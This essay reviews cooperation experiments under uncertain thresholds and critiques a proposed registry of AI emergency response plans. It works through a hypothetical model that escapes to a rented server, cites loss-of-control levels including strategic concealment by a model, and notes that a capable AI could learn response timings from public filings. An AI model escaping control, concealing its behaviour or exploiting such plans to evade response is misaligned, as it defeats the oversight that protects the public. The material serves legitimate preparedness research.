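A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Ten players each lose 30 if their total contributions fall short of a threshold, and each unit a player gives costs that player 1. Suppose the players know the threshold is 150 and each gives 15. A player who withdraws saves 15 but loses 30 because the total falls short. Nobody gains by withdrawing, so cooperation holds.

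If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra unit given within that range cuts the risk of loss by 1 in 100. That is worth 0.3 to the giver and 3 to the whole group, but it costs the giver 1. Each player therefore holds back, even though if each gave 20, they would remove the risk and be 10 better off than if they gave nothing and lost 30.

A narrower range makes each unit more valuable. If the range is 20 units wide, one more unit cuts the risk by 1 in 20, which is worth 1.5 to the giver, more than the unit costs. With these numbers, players hold back once the range is wider than 30.

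Barrett and Dannenberg calculated the same dividing line for their own game before testing it. An expensive chip cost €1 and earned its buyer 5 cents, so the net cost was 95 cents. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 puts the line at 15.8 chips. The range of 145 to 155 is 10 chips wide, which is below the line, and the next range is 20 wide, which is above it. Behaviour changed where predicted, although players facing ranges wider than 15.8 chips still bought far more than the zero chips expected from purely self-interested players.

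### Pledges, payments and distrust

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, players pledged 15.8 chips each on average and bought 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, 66 per cent said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. When the threshold was known, 71 per cent said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would do or to build trust. The best target for the group was 200 chips, but only 29 per cent of players proposed it, partly because others thought a lower figure would be more believable.

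Mengesha cites the 2014 study for the claim that cooperation collapses when the "location or consequences" of a threshold are uncertain. The claim holds for location but not for consequences. The 2014 study kept the loss fixed, and in 2012 all ten groups succeeded when only the size of the loss was uncertain.

He also attributes the collapse to doubt about others' responses, which makes each actor expect less cooperation and so contribute less. Neither paper gives this doubt as the main cause. In the example above, a player who knows for certain that the other nine will each give 20 still does better by giving nothing, because that saves 20 and adds only 6 to the expected loss.

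The students distrusted one another. With the widest range, 41 per cent did not trust the others at all to keep their pledges, compared with 2 per cent when the threshold was known. About 30 per cent gave distrust or resignation as the main reason for what they paid. But the students in both versions trusted people in general about equally, so most of the distrust probably came from the game, where they could see that the others had a reason to hold back.

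Mengesha's explanation fits better when the threshold is known or nearly known, because players then want to pay as long as others do. When the range was 145 to 155 and a group's pledges added up to too little, some players bought more than they had pledged and others bought less. Better information about one another might have helped them. When the range is wide, publishing response plans, or any other remedy that works only by revealing intentions, does not remove the incentive to hold back.

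### Repeated games, warnings and leaders

Governments and companies deal with one another more than once, so later experiments let players respond to what others had paid. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4. If the group's total missed the threshold, players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Every group reached the threshold when it was known to be €120, but groups did worse when it could be anything from €0 to €240.

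Groups did worst when they did not know the odds either. For this condition, one student in another room distributed 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds without knowing what they were for, and one ball was later drawn to set the threshold. This is closer to deep uncertainty than spinning a wheel, though players still knew every possible outcome. Early, credible commitments to pay helped groups cope.

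Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used almost the same game with 240 people in Australia and added a warning halfway through. Groups had a 90 per cent chance of averting the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and 42 per cent when it could be anything from $0 to $240. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help (38 per cent), but one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent.

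With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be luck, although payments clearly increased after the narrower warning. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that even after that warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Paying it would have cost each player $2 more than an equal share of $120.

Uncertainty reduced success less in these repeated games than in the one-shot games, where it cut the chance of success almost to zero. The repeated games also differed in that groups in both studies, when facing the full range of possible thresholds, paid about 101 on average, close to the total that would have maximised their expected earnings. A group could therefore cooperate quite well and still suffer the loss.

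Communication seems to help most when players have something to coordinate on. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and others in which players knew the threshold. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and let three richer players pay nothing. Groups reached the threshold much more often if players could then exchange pledges, because the rich could offer to make up the difference. In another 2011 experiment, an interim target halfway through the game modestly improved the odds of success.

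Reviewing one another's promises achieves less. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that a review process was more likely to change targets and pledges than actual payments, and that any increase in payments was small. The players evidently cared what others thought of their promises, but not enough to pay much more.

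One experiment included dangers that players could not have listed in advance. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024), groups of five students ran an imaginary settlement on Mars. Each player divided ten units of time per round between personal goals and shared infrastructure, which needed 25 units a round just to offset wear and tear. Cards introduced events such as dust storms and crop failures. Only 15 of 41 groups survived.

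Janssen and colleagues excluded games in which software had replaced a player who dropped out. In the remaining games, groups that survived exchanged about 10 per cent more chat per round than groups that failed, and about 32 per cent more during damaging events. Players whom others named as leaders talked more than average and often proposed how much everyone should invest. These results support setting up venues and practising before a crisis, but only weakly, because the study had no comparison group without surprises and members of failing groups may have stopped talking because their group was failing.

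### From students to AI developers

One reason to expect better results in AI is that there are fewer players. In the simplified example, the group as a whole stood to lose 300. If only two players shared that loss, each would lose 150, and contributing one more unit would be worth 1.5 to the giver, more than the unit itself. The United States and China, or a handful of frontier developers, might therefore have more reason to contribute than ten students did. This assumes they would bear the loss themselves. If a company's model caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the company would have less incentive to contribute.

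A student who bought chips in the experiment lost only the money, while a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Developers are also unequal, and a company that is behind may suspect that a proposed pause is meant to keep it behind. The 2011 experiment with rich and poor players suggests that the leading companies could help by offering to take on more of the burden, but those players knew exactly how much money they needed to raise.

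Repeated contact helps only if each side can see what the others do. Players in the repeated games saw exactly what each person had paid after every round, but a frontier developer cannot easily tell how much a rival spends on security or what it is doing with an unreleased model. The players were also anonymous and knew when the game would end, so the experiments provide little evidence about how reputation or the threat of later retaliation would affect companies and governments.

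The biggest difference between the threshold games and AI is that all the players knew a threshold existed and accepted the same range for it, whereas people in AI disagree about whether there is one. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which groups with an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups with none. A company that doubts there is a threshold would presumably contribute less than one that only doubts where it lies. None of these experiments put people who believed in a threshold in the same group as people who doubted it.

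Better tests of AI models could narrow the range, but the results suggest they would have to narrow it a lot. Governments could instead choose a limit, like the "red lines" in the Chatham House proposals. Everyone would then know the limit, but crossing it would not automatically cause the loss, so governments would need to penalize anyone who crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for climate change and point to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which worked without anyone knowing how much damage the ozone layer could take.

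The games also involve paying to prevent a disaster, whereas coordination capacity is mostly for responding to one. Much of that capacity, such as a contact point or an agreed set of terms, is cheap by comparison. The closest equivalent in the original game is perhaps the ten cheap chips each player could buy. Each chip cost 10 cents, returned 5 cents to the buyer and earned the whole group 50 cents. Even with the widest range of thresholds, 36 per cent of players bought exactly ten chips, and many explained that the chips were cheap or that ten was a compromise between their own interest and the group's. But if all ten players had stopped there, the group would have bought 100 chips and had no chance of averting the loss.

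## A proposed registry of response plans

Preparation is more useful when each organisation knows what the others have prepared. For example, a developer that plans to call a cloud provider in an emergency needs to know how the provider will respond. Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which companies and government agencies would set out, before a crisis, what they would do if certain things happened. Many industries already keep risk registers, which list known hazards with their likelihood and a planned response, but the proposed registry would also cover failures that have not happened yet.

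### How it would work

The design has four steps:

1. An independent technical panel, whose members rotate, chooses a set of scenarios and specifies the harm each could cause.
2. Frontier developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan gives the threshold at which the filer will act, the action it will take and the resources it has set aside.
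3. A public authority compares the plans, which follow a standard format and carry a date. It looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts, and suggests changes.
4. The filers rehearse. The panel revises the scenarios as exercises and real incidents reveal problems.

In one passage Mengesha has the public authority, rather than the panel, choose the scenarios. The panel seems the better option, because government agencies would also be filing plans and might favour scenarios they already know how to handle.

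Filers would have to explain their triggers and their reasoning, including how they would handle ambiguous test results and how long their managers would take to decide.

The scenarios could be shared widely, but only the organisations involved and the authority would see the plans.

Organisations would also need a reason to write good plans. Mengesha suggests rewarding them with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when one of their triggers was met. Regulators would keep a running score for each company and use it to decide how closely to audit the company and how much capital it must hold.

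### An escaped model that does nothing

Mengesha's example of a model that escapes but cannot improve itself shows what a comparison might find. Suppose a developer learns from its logs that an unreleased model was copied to a server rented from a cloud provider. The copy is not running. Nobody knows whether the model copied itself or a thief copied it, or whether other copies exist.

The three filings below are illustrative, and no company or agency has written them.

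| Filer | If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its logs show that a copy of a model has left its systems | Asks the cloud provider within 1 hour to secure the copy; tells the agency within 24 hours | Six engineers on call |
| Cloud provider | Another company reports stolen or dangerous files on a server | Closes the account and erases the server within 4 hours | Its existing abuse team |
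| Agency | A developer reports an escaped model | Obtains a legal order within 12 hours to preserve the server | Two forensic analysts and a lawyer |

Each plan is reasonable by itself. But if everyone acts at the last permitted moment, the developer calls the provider at hour 1 and the provider erases the server at hour 5. The erasure destroys the best evidence of how the copy got there and whether there are others. The agency hears about the escape at hour 24 and gets its order at hour 36, which is 31 hours too late.

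Someone comparing the filings would notice that the developer asks the provider to "secure" the copy, probably meaning keep it safe for study, but the provider plans to erase it. This is easy to fix. The provider could disconnect the server and keep it sealed, and the developer could notify the provider and the agency at the same time. The comparison would also show that none of the three has promised to warn other cloud providers to look for copies.

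### Testing plans against many futures

The provider has reason to want the copy erased, because somebody could steal or restart a model that investigators keep. Robust Decision Making, the stress-testing method behind the proposal, is meant for choices like this one. Planners test each plan in a computer model of many possible futures, look for what the plan's failures have in common, then amend the plan and test it again. An early study compared carbon taxes, clean-technology subsidies, both together and neither across 1,611 possible futures, and the combination was the most robust.

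A small version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. The costs run from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| Plan | Accident, one copy | Accident, several copies | Thief about to run the copy | False alarm | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase at once | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Isolate and study | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Leave in place and watch | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

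A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. For example, if several copies exist, erasing has a loss of 9 and isolating, the best plan, has a loss of 4, so erasing has a regret of 5.

Erasing has the lowest average loss if all four futures are equally likely. But nobody knows how likely they are, and erasing goes badly wrong if other copies exist. Isolating's regret never exceeds 3, so a planner who wants to limit the worst mistake would choose it and accept a higher loss in the other three futures.

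The method also narrows disagreements. If the other three futures are equally likely, isolating is better on average than erasing once the chance of several copies exceeds about 32 per cent. The developer and the provider therefore only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

Planners can define robustness in other ways, and the definition may change which plan is most robust. Some prefer the plan that does acceptably well in the most futures. If they accept any cost up to 2, erasing is acceptable in three of the four futures and isolating in only one. If they accept any cost up to 4, isolating is acceptable in all four.

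For AI, the estimates of harm are the weakest part of the exercise. Water planners can check their models against decades of rainfall records, but anyone estimating the harm from an escaped model would be guessing. The exercise would still help them find out which guesses matter. Here, the choice between erasing and isolating depends mainly on how likely it is that other copies exist and how much harm they could do, so investigators should look for other copies first.

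### Plans that change as the evidence does

A plan can also include points at which to switch to a different measure. Flood planners in the Netherlands and on the Thames use this approach, known as adaptive pathways. They work out when the present measure will stop being good enough, then choose a signpost, something they can measure that will warn them in time to replace it. Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres, the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and a new wall takes 20 years to build. Engineers must start building when the rise reaches 30 centimetres.

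For the escaped model, the provider could first isolate the server. If investigators found transfers to other machines in its records, the agency would alert other cloud providers. If they found none within ten days, the provider could erase the copy. Isolation comes first because it keeps open the option of erasing the copy later, and erasure cannot be undone.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers something close to a set of signposts. Its level 2 covers isolated incidents in AI products already in use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment by a model and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. A registry could attach actions to each level so that its members act together.

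Most of those actions would have to come at levels 2 and 3. Flood planners have found that extreme events make poor signposts because they are too rare to reveal a trend in time. California made a similar mistake when it tied most of its reporting duty to deaths and injuries. A new AI model might also skip a level, whereas the sea rises gradually.

### What developers and governments do now

Developers' safety frameworks are the closest existing equivalent to a registry filing. Anthropic assigns models to AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. According to Mengesha, the frameworks also include early-warning tests, monitoring after release and named decision-makers. A company could copy much of this into the registry, but it would have to add what it expects from outside organisations and what they can expect from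 it.

Competing companies' rules can also interact in ways that none of the companies intends. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach lets a company lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without it. A company can reasonably object to a restriction that its competitor avoids. But anyone reading the plans side by side would see that if every developer had this rule, one careless company could release all the others from their promises.

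Other researchers have worked on emergency plans for AI without proposing a registry. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and calls for developers to write escalation procedures and train staff to use them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in measures that restrict what an AI system could attack. Response plans would be of little use in such an incident, but comparing the plans filed in the registry might show which ones wrongly assume that somebody can still switch the system off.

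*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND tested how officials might react to a cyberattack. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The simulated attack had hit vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody knew who was behind it. The players wanted to deter further Chinese action around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI agent had acted alone, and they could hardly do both.

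Using the same reasoning as in the regret table, the players then looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals exploiting a fictional AI model that their own government had helped to fund. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold. They also had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. A registry could supply the threshold, but it would not by itself give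 governments an independent source of information.

These exercises support Mengesha's account of the problem more than his proposed solution. RAND's researchers wrote or helped write the scenarios, and people who have just struggled through a simulated crisis will naturally ask for better plans. None of the exercises tested whether a registry would have helped.

The AI companies are rehearsing too, though partly for a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a large cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment.

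The planning Curi describes is mainly about political fallout. The companies are hurrying to educate members of Congress because they want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they are preparing for a policy window. That work may affect which bills pass, but it does not establish who would disconnect a server or whom that person would call first.

A government exercise in June 2024 came closer to what a registry would need. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, practised sharing information about threats. This suggests that developers, cloud providers and officials will rehearse together when invited. Cross-border exercises are rarer,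 and Qiao and colleagues identify them as one of the clearest gaps in the 24 countries they assessed.

### What exercises improve

Most of the evidence on exercises comes from health care. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research in 2017 and found that participants usually felt better prepared and understood their own and their partners' roles better, and that organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies followed participants long enough to see whether they did better in a real emergency. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* explains that large health emergencies are too rare to give researchers much data. If things go well, AI emergencies will also be too rare to provide much data.

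Training can make people feel more prepared without adding much to their knowledge. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors worked through a simulated disaster. The group's confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but its average score on a medical knowledge test rose only from 63 to 64 per cent.

*Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* reports a better result for staff at care homes and similar places. Among the 30 who completed questionnaires before and after the exercise, median scores rose from 4 to 5 on subjects such as how to obtain antiviral drugs. But staff rated their own readiness on what looks like the same scale, so the scores on those subjects may also measure confidence.

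Exercises seem more reliable as a way of finding faults in a plan. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* lists recurring problems, including confusion over who was in charge and poor communication with the public. According to *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*, an exercise is effective only if somebody corrects the faults it finds.

Exercises can be simple. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, found that simple simulations produce many of the same benefits as full-scale drills, at much lower cost. Advice on how to design exercises is based on little research, though. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* began with more than 400 studies and found 15 that met its criteria.

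For the registry, this evidence favours short, frequent exercises designed to find conflicts between plans, with a named person responsible for each correction. It also supports Mengesha's own worry that organisations may mistake a filed plan for preparation. Exercises that mainly raise confidence could make this worse.

### Where the registry could fail

Organisations may file plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Governments left the IAEA's accident guidelines unused before Chernobyl, and an AI company could similarly file a plan and then ignore it. Mengesha proposes to address this by scoring the quality of plans and making companies post bonds.

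Bonds would be difficult to get right. Suppose a company posts $50 million and promises to withdraw a model if it behaves dangerously. If withdrawal costs $10 million a day in lost sales, a withdrawal of more than five days would cost the company more than forfeiting the bond. A larger bond would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also give the company more reason to write a vague trigger or decide that the trigger had not been met. The authority would need its own evidence of what happened, but in many cases only the company would have observed it. No one has tried such a bond for frontier AI.

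The panel may also choose the wrong scenarios. A short list could miss failures that cross from one field into another, while a long one would produce shallow plans. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so the panel would have little to build on. Mengesha sensibly wants exercises and incidents to correct the library over time, but some of those corrections would come from the early failures that he fears may be too harmful to learn from. The panel could reduce the problem by running some exercises on scenarios the filers have never seen, because a plan for an escaped model that also helps with an unfamiliar cyberattack is probably a good one.

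Whoever chooses the scenarios has power over everyone who must prepare for them. Companies may press for a narrow list, and officials for a wide one that enlarges their agency's role. Mengesha recognises both dangers and relies on the panel's independence and rotating membership to guard against them. But rotation does not change the fact that many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or may want to. Requiring the panel to publish the scenarios it rejects, with reasons, would make pressure from either side easier to see.

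Restricting access to the registry would reduce the risk of misuse but make coordination harder. A thief who read the cloud provider's filing would learn that it erases servers within four hours, and a capable AI model could learn the same thing if the filing were public. But organisations need to know one another's plans to coordinate, and tighter restrictions mean fewer of them will. A hospital that depends on a cloud provider may never learn that the provider plans to shut down part of its service in an emergency. Mengesha replies that governments already use tiered access to control computing hardware. That is a weak precedent, because documents are far easier to copy than chips. A better approach might be to give each organisation only the parts of other plans that affect it.

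False alarms could spread through linked plans. If a developer's warning triggers an agency alert, and several cloud providers suspend accounts in response, one misread log could interrupt thousands of businesses. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up, but he does not say how to balance the two. Filers could start with steps that are easy to reverse and require a second source before taking more drastic ones. The public authority could also trace in advance what each trigger would set off, which it could not do if the plans stayed in separate companies.

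Mengesha does not discuss antitrust law, which could discourage American companies from joining. A promise to pause a model if a rival pauses might look like an agreement between competitors to restrict supply. Companies would be safer filing separately with a public authority than negotiating with one another, and safer still if they omitted prices and release dates. They would probably also want explicit legal protection. The expiring US law on sharing cyber threat information contains an antitrust exemption for such exchanges between companies. Congress could write a similar exemption for response plans, though it would need to exclude agreements about ordinary commercial decisions.

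A more general objection is that nobody could enforce the plans. Mengesha replies that starting with an imperfect arrangement is better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions need time to learn. He cites the International Health Regulations, under which countries' abilities have lagged behind their formal commitments. The example also supports his critics, because by 2020 governments had been practising under those rules for more than a decade, and many still did little when WHO raised the alarm.

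He also doubts that rival governments will agree on global rules, and suggests beginning with a national registry, a group of developers or two friendly countries such as the United States and Britain. These groups would not need identical procedures, only compatible ones that they could connect later. A partial registry would still help its members, though in the escaped-model example it would be much less useful without the cloud provider. The threshold experiments also suggest that members who know one another's plans may still refuse to pay for expensive precautions.

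The smallest version that Mengesha thinks worthwhile needs only a set of scenarios, willing filers, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. It lacks the bonds and rewards meant to keep filers honest, but it would be cheap enough to try. Organisers could give several teams of developers, cloud providers and officials the same unfamiliar scenario, let half the teams read one another's plans beforehand, and count how often the teams' actions interfered with each other.
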